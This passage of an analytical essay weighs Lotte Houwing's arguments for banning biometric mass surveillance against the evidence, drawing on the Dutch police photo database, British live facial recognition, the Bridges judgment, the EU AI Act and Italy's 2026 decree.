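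The Netherlands has a clearer case of an unfair list. According to Vrij Nederland's *Overheid schendt eigen wet en verzamelt miljoenen pasfoto’s* (2026) ("Government breaks its own law and collects millions of passport photos"), the Dutch police keep eight million photographs of non-European migrants, whom they do not suspect of any crime, in a database called CATCH-vreemdelingen. The government had acknowledged for months that using the database in criminal investigations had no basis in law, but the police were still using it when the article appeared in May 2026. Experts told the magazine that the practice sustains and even strengthens systemic discrimination.

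Suppose a camera films two burglars, a migrant from outside Europe and a man born in the Netherlands, and neither has a criminal record. A search of the database of migrant photographs can identify only the migrant. If the software makes mistakes, the search can also wrongly flag innocent migrants as suspects, but not innocent Dutch-born men. Perfect software would prevent these false matches, but the search would still identify only the migrant burglar. People are in the database because of their origin and migration status, not because of anything they have done, so the condition for injustice is met.

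Police use the database for investigations, and there is no sign that they compare passers-by with it live. It confirms that accurate recognition can be unjust, but the obvious remedy is to stop searching those photographs for suspects, which would not require a ban on every watchlist in every street. Houwing's argument supports a ban only if lists in an unequal society will always be unfair enough to outweigh the benefits. That general claim would also count against arrest warrants and printed wanted posters, which the same police draw up in the same society.

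She would have to answer that the difference is scale. An officer can remember perhaps a few dozen faces from a poster, while a camera system can compare everyone who passes with thousands. If the list is unfair, better software applies it more thoroughly, so the technology does become more dangerous as it improves. The same is true when a government is looking for peaceful protesters, who are safer if the system fails to recognise them. Greater accuracy is simply an improvement when the list is fair and the purpose is lawful.

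Better accuracy can also lead to more use. The Metropolitan Police had paused its live system and said the NPL's 2023 results gave it the confidence to resume. It deployed the system six times in 2022, 23 times in 2023, 180 times in 2024 and 231 times in 2025. Other things also changed in those years, including the government's enthusiasm, but a good test result removed one reason for restraint. This increase is relevant to Houwing's rejection of a moratorium that would end once the errors are fixed.

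### Sorting people

Houwing's broader objection is to what happens after a system recognises someone. She uses the surveillance scholar David Lyon's definition of surveillance as focused attention to personal details in order to influence, manage or control people. She compares biometric surveillance to the Dutch version of the board game *Guess Who?*, in which players ask about hats and other features and flip down everyone who doesn't fit. Biometric surveillance sorts people in a similar way and then applies different rules to them. This is the second meaning of her phrase "walking barcodes". A scanner reads the code, and the file behind it determines how an official treats the person. She also mentions Chinese software built to recognise Uighurs, which would be worse for them if it made no mistakes.

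Cameras that look for unusual behaviour can also treat people unfairly even when their measurements are correct. A system that learns how most people walk through a station may flag a man with a limp because it has measured his gait accurately. Training data that includes many people who limp could help. But as long as the software treats rarity as a sign of danger, it will flag people with rare conditions more often.

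Her complaint that a yes-or-no decision hides the doubt in a risk score is less specific to software. Suppose a border system gives 100 travellers a score of 0.7, and 70 of them are hiding something. If guards search all 100, they search 30 people for nothing. But a guard without software also has to decide whether to search someone, and usually does not write down how sure he was. The better complaint is about guards who treat the score as a fact. An authority can reduce that danger by attaching only a mild consequence to a high score, such as one more question.

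Emotion recognition raises a different difficulty, because it isn't clear what an accurate result would be. An identity document can show whether a facial recognition alert identified the right person. Emotion recognition software assumes that the same facial movements express the same feelings in everyone. If they do not, training the software on more faces will not fix it, and equal error rates would only mean that it is equally unreliable for all groups. Houwing's example is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project in which a virtual agent questioned travellers, analysed small movements of their faces and gave them a reliability score that determined whether they faced further checks.

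In the opinion, Houwing compares this kind of software to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face. The comparison fits programs that claim to infer personality from facial dimensions. It is less apt for programs that try to detect a passing emotion, since people do sometimes read anger or fear correctly in a face. But a frightened traveller may be afraid of the guard, so correctly detecting her fear would not show that she is lying.

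### Biased officers and auditable software

Defenders of facial recognition can reply that the alternative is a police officer, who may be prejudiced too. The stop and search figures give some reason to worry about this, although they do not show how much of the gap comes from prejudice. Software can be tested repeatedly on the same 100,000 faces, and its operator can raise the match threshold if the results differ by group. An officer's hunches cannot be tested this way, and he may not know why he stopped one man rather than another. If officers relied on matches instead of hunches, they might stop fewer innocent people.

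Houwing answers that software can discriminate on a much larger scale than a biased individual, while its apparent neutrality hides the bias. It is also doubtful that the software replaces officers' hunches. London's mayor told Garbett that the police use live facial recognition to support wider operations, so officers on the same street can still stop people for other reasons. Officers also help decide who goes on the watchlist, where to put the cameras and how to respond to an alert, and a laboratory test of the algorithm doesn't cover any of these decisions.

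An audit can cover more than the algorithm. One of the Cambridge studies in Essex examined who appears on watchlists, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has recommended that police forces routinely test for bias from the composition of the list as well as from the software. Essex Police paused its cameras after the Cambridge researchers found a possible bias. The force sought further tests and announced that it was ready to start again. But Big Brother Watch pointed out that the force had earlier justified its settings with a threshold of 0.6 from the NPL's test of another company's software.

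The Police National Database is a worse example for those who rely on audits. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said the regulator had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The police could have reduced this measurable bias but preferred a longer list of suspects.

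## Why does she want a ban and not safeguards or a pause?

Houwing doubts that governments will keep safeguards in place once they have the technology. She argues that two alternatives to a ban, a moratorium and new regulation, would each help biometric surveillance become established.

### A pause

The groups that wanted a moratorium in 2020 argued that nobody had demonstrated a need for facial recognition, that it was inaccurate and biased, and that it lacked a legal framework. In its January 2020 post, Bits of Freedom accepts these points but thinks they are poor grounds for a pause. Governments have often introduced surveillance without showing that it was needed, so asking for proof offers little protection. Developers may reduce the errors to a level that politicians find acceptable, and the pause would then end with Houwing's main objection unanswered. Asking for a legal framework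 suggests that current law does not settle whether facial recognition is allowed, which she denies.

She thinks a moratorium mainly gives people time to get used to the technology and companies time to lobby and find customers, while campaigners have to mobilise the public so often that people tire of it. She is just as sceptical of companies that hold back voluntarily. In 2020 IBM announced that it would give up general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon barred the police from using its software for a year. Houwing finds it hard to see these moves as anything but a PR stunt. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, asked IBM which contracts it would end and what "general purpose" meant, and IBM replied without answering any of its questions.

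Opponents can also use the time a pause provides, and much depends on what has to happen before it ends. A proposal published by Interface combines an immediate moratorium on live recognition in public places with a new regulator. The regulator would judge whether each use is proportionate as well as whether the software works, so better accuracy alone would not end the moratorium.

Italy introduced Europe's first moratorium on public facial recognition, according to ARTICLE 19's *EU authoritarian technological surveillance versus fundamental rights*. In 2026 Italy authorised police to use the technology live, which fits Houwing's prediction. But police in Britain, which had no national moratorium, expanded their use of it much earlier, so the Italian pause may have delayed the technology even if it did not stop it.

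### Rules that widen

A law that sets conditions for face surveillance also permits it whenever those conditions are met. Houwing expects function creep, the gradual spread of a system or its data to purposes beyond the original one. A government can widen the legal basis. If the law allows scanning only against terrorism, people's protection depends on whom the government calls a terrorist. Houwing cites a report about non-violent groups on a British counter-terrorism list. Officials can also give other agencies access to the data. Her example is SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases to look for welfare fraud.

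SyRI is an awkward example for her because existing law stopped the kind of data sharing she fears: a Dutch court ruled in February 2020 that the system violated human rights. Neither example involved facial recognition, so her argument was mostly a prediction when she wrote the opinion.

There is now more direct evidence. Dutch police searched photographs of migrants for criminal suspects without a legal basis, and Hungary extended facial recognition to people attending Pride marches. McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that British immigration authorities now have their own rules for the technology. In November 2026 the British government announced a law covering the police "and other public bodies". The law should also help the police adopt emerging surveillance technologies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework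 for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

Some of the British expansion only adds cameras for the same use. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans, and London's police plan to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Immigration enforcement is a new purpose, but the Dutch photographs are a clearer example of one because officials reused data they had collected for something else.

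The British case shows that function creep is a real danger, but not that regulation causes it, which complicates Houwing's account. Police there expanded their use of live facial recognition before parliament had passed any dedicated law. Biometric Update's *The use of live FRT by British police* describes a House of Lords committee's warning in January 2024 that the technology lacked a clear legal foundation.

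A later parliament can also repeal a ban, so Houwing needs a reason to think a ban would last longer than a restriction. One possible reason is that a ban leaves no cameras or specialised police units that somebody will want to put to new uses. Gikay (2022), a legal scholar who questions whether a complete ban is reasonable, accepts part of this argument. He warns that stations, airports and car parks could fill with cameras that the police can activate for live identification when they see a need.

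### Everyone is scanned

Even if a law's purpose stayed narrow, Houwing would object to the scan itself. In her view, mass surveillance starts by treating everyone as a suspect, so people must keep showing there is no reason to investigate them. She adds that the databases tend to grow, citing a 2016 study that found half of American adults were in police facial recognition databases.

"Suspect" is too strong a word. A ticket inspector who checks every passenger does not suspect each of them. Houwing can more easily defend the claim that the police use an intrusive power on people without a reason specific to them. How bad that is depends partly on how intrusive the scan is.

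The case of Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, supports Houwing's view that a scan affects people who are not on the watchlist. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition among shoppers in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. The system almost immediately deleted the face templates of people who matched nobody on the watchlist, but the English courts still treated the scan as an interference with private life.

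In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. Its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also not properly assessed the privacy risks or done enough to check the software for racial and sex bias. But the court found the scanning proportionate. The judges considered the effect on Bridges negligible, and held that scanning many other people did not give it more weight.

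Houwing's argument depends on giving weight to more than the harm to each individual, because she thinks the harm falls on public life as a whole. One car's exhaust does no noticeable harm, yet a city may restrict traffic because of the total. Similarly, if scanning changes how people use a square, a court that considers one passer-by at a time will miss that change. She still has to show that the total harm is large, and the evidence that cameras keep people away from protests in democracies is mixed.

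Immediate deletion reduces the total, because nobody can search the crowd afterwards. The Bridges judgment also suggests that courts can correct bad rules without a ban, and the High Court has since rejected Shaun Thompson's challenge to London's rules. Houwing could reply that this is how limited legitimisation works, since the successful challenge in Bridges led to better rules but the cameras stayed.

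### Does European law already forbid it?

The January 2020 post states that "face surveillance is illegal". Houwing's opinion a few months later says only that the mass processing of biometric data "seems to be at odds" with European human rights and data protection law. The chapter again makes the stronger claim that the law leaves no space for it.

Her claim is strongest against private companies. The GDPR prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exception such as explicit consent applies, and shoppers do not give valid consent by walking past a sign at a supermarket door. The police mostly come under a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Article 10 lets them process biometric data only when strictly necessary, with suitable safeguards, and normally only if EU or national law authorises it. Houwing doubts that any law could meet these conditions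 and still allow the police to scan a crowd.

Strict necessity requires the police to show that a less intrusive method would not work and that they process no more data than the task requires. If they scan 50,000 people to find one, almost all the data they process is about people who have nothing to do with the investigation. The EU's Court of Justice gave this kind of reasoning some support in Tele2 Sverige (2016), when it ruled that states may not make companies store everybody's phone traffic and location data to fight crime. But stored phone records reveal far more than a template that disappears within a second, because they show where people have been and whom they called. Defenders of scanning can also reply that scanning everyone in a station is necessary if that is the only way to find a kidnapper there.

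Houwing's allies have made more cautious claims about the police. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* says that the directive does not clearly prohibit the processing of biometric data. Her own organisation, Bits of Freedom, granted in *The European Commission does not sufficiently understand the need* (2022) that current rules are less restrictive for law enforcement. Her claim about the police is therefore better understood as an argument about how courts should apply the directive than as a description of settled law.

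Europe's data protection regulators share her conclusion. Their joint board called for a broad ban in 2021 and again in its 2022 guidelines for the police. Bits of Freedom's *Toezichthouders wijzen de weg naar een breder verbod op gezichtsherkenning* ("Regulators point the way to a broader ban on facial recognition") quotes the board's statement that remote biometric identification in public "does not have a place in a democratic society". The board added that retrospective use is not necessarily less intrusive than live use. The guidelines carry weight with national regulators but do not bind courts.

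### From enforcement to an explicit ban

In the 2020 opinion, Houwing preferred enforcement of existing law to a new ban, because enforcement strengthens a framework that also protects people against much else. But she worried that disagreement about the law could lead to a long process of trial and error, and that enforcement might be the weakest link. She therefore wrote that an explicit ban "might be needed". By 2022 her emphasis had shifted to demanding a ban from EU and national legislators, though she still called for existing rules to be enforced.

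The two positions are consistent if the ban only spells out what the law already implies, as legislators sometimes do when people ignore a general rule. They are harder to reconcile with her warning that calling for new rules makes current law look ambiguous, since calling for a ban can do the same. Asking for a ban also risks legislators adding exceptions that turn a disputed prohibition into an explicit permission. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) accuses the EU of moving in that direction by providing for live recognition that no member state had explicitly allowed before.

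Relying on enforcement would have avoided that risk, but enforcement has been poor. The Dutch police, for example, continued to use the migrant photographs.

### Can anything justify a scan?

The January 2020 post rules out every exception, on the grounds that no "balancing act, or proportionality assessment" could make face surveillance fair or just. In 2021, Sander Dekker, the Dutch minister for legal protection, shared the regulators' concerns but thought a complete ban too heavy a measure, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable. He wanted a policy of "no, unless", which would permit facial recognition under strict conditions for weighty interests such as fighting serious crime.

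Tony Porter and Nicole Benjamin Fink argued in Euronews in August 2023 that the European Commission had proved an effective regulator and that a blanket ban on police use would benefit only criminals. Porter, a former British surveillance camera commissioner, had since joined Corsight, whose software Essex Police uses. They are wrong that only criminals would benefit, since such a ban would also protect peaceful protesters like Nikolay Glukhin.

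Gikay (2023) makes a more careful case for what he calls incrementalism, in which legislators regulate a technology step by step while its risks are still unknown. He bases this partly on the British police's experience. He and Houwing disagree about whether a country can remove the cameras if they prove harmful. If it can, trying them carries little risk, but Houwing believes that pilots tend to become permanent, which would make the first decision the most important.

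The benefits are real but poorly measured. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Croydon cameras led to the arrest of people wanted for rape and kidnap, and crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year. The announcement does not compare Croydon with a similar area that had no cameras, so the fall may have had other causes. In *A limited ban on biometric surveillance undermines its own potential* (2022), a speech to the European Parliament, Bits of Freedom reported that Dutch police ran about 1,000 retrospective searches a year and found a match in about a tenth of them. The police could not show how much these matches had helped, or whether less intrusive methods could have identified the same people.

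A kidnapped child is the hardest case for Houwing. Suppose the police have a photograph of the kidnapper, scan one station for an hour and delete everything except a match. Her rule forbids this. She could answer that an exception for emergencies requires a permanent system, because the police need cameras and software in place before the kidnapping. But the police could bring the equipment in a van when they need it. Her answer would also weigh one consequence against another, which is the balancing she rejects.

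Houwing's refusal to weigh the benefits of surveillance against its harms also undermines her legal claim. The European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture absolutely, but it lets states restrict the right to private life within limits. Courts apply those limits by assessing proportionality, so she cannot rely on the Convention while rejecting that assessment. Under the EU Charter, a measure that destroys the essence of a right is unlawful whatever its benefits. Houwing could avoid the problem by arguing that biometric surveillance does this, but she does not develop that argument.

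Her organisation accepts in its speech that the interests of citizens and the police have to be weighed, and in her own opinion piece she calls the costs of the technology "too high". The most defensible reading is that she has weighed the practice as a whole and does not want the police to weigh it again for each deployment. Legislators often make rules this way, but they have to remain open to revising them if new evidence about benefits and harms emerges.

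### What the EU now bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, prohibits the police from using live biometric identification in public places. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Kindt (2025), in *EU biometric data regulation*, describes three exceptions:

- a targeted search for victims or missing people;
- a qualified threat to people's lives or safety, or of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists.

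A member state has to pass a law before its police can use the exceptions, and a judge or an independent authority must normally authorise each use in advance. Ordinary theft is not on the list of crimes, although theft in some form is the most common reason for arrests made using live facial recognition in London.

| Use in public places | Houwing's demand | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Ban | Ban with three exceptions |
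| Retrospective identification by police | Ban | Permitted as high-risk, with extra rules |
| Live identification by shops | Ban | High-risk, but no ban |
| Emotion recognition | Ban | Ban only at work and in education |

Houwing called the ban in the 2021 draft too narrow, its exceptions too broad and its wording unclear. The first criticism still largely applies, because the ban on identification covers only live use by the police. EDRi considers use by anyone else already prohibited, but Kindt finds no such ban in the Act, and her reading fits the text better. The GDPR still restricts use by shops. The final Act goes further than the draft on one point that matters to Houwing, by banning the untargeted collection of faces from the internet for recognition databases such as Clearview AI's.

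The Act requires retrospective searches to be authorised and targeted. Bits of Freedom argued in its 2022 speech that the line between live and retrospective use is arbitrary, and asked whether a tennis match broadcast with a 50-second delay is still live. Retrospective searches can also reveal more than live ones, such as how many demonstrations somebody attended in the past month.

Some of the safeguards may also change. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) warned in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* that amendments proposed by the European Commission would weaken protection against the most dangerous systems. The proposals were still under debate in March 2026.

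### Italy and the Netherlands

The exceptions can lead to proposals like Italy's draft decree on police facial recognition. In July 2026 the Italian opposition objected to the decree because it would let the police collect biometric data in advance from people under no suspicion, as Barbera (2026) reports in *Riconoscimento facciale con l'IA, il governo accelera ma Pd e M5S insorgono*. Houwing objects on similar grounds. A Commission spokesman said the EU did not want AI to track people's daily movements in public and called this "a clear ban", according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026).

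The Italian cabinet approved an amended decree on 4 August. It requires checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, forbids permanent biometric archives and requires images to be deleted after seven days, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Vinciguerra (2026) notes in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* that the core of the plan stayed the same. McConvey (2026) reports in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* that Italy had switched on live recognition by 1 October.

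Houwing can point out that Italy's government built a working system under the ban's exceptions within twenty months of the ban taking effect. Her opponents can reply that the Act gave the Commission grounds to intervene, and that the government then added safeguards. Without the Act, Italy would have had to meet only the vaguer test of strict necessity.

The Dutch government has been more restrained, though it has resisted new rules of its own. In 2024 the MP Barbara Kathmann proposed that it map the use of facial recognition and examine a licence requirement for public space. An official note, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Kamerbrief gezichtsherkenning naar aanleiding van de motie Kathmann* (2024), advised that existing law was strict enough. It also argued that licences would fit poorly with the GDPR, which makes the organisation using the data responsible for complying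 with the law. Dutch police may not use live identification in public unless the Netherlands passes a law that opens the exceptions. This gives Houwing the ban she wants on live identification, but police can still search recorded images.
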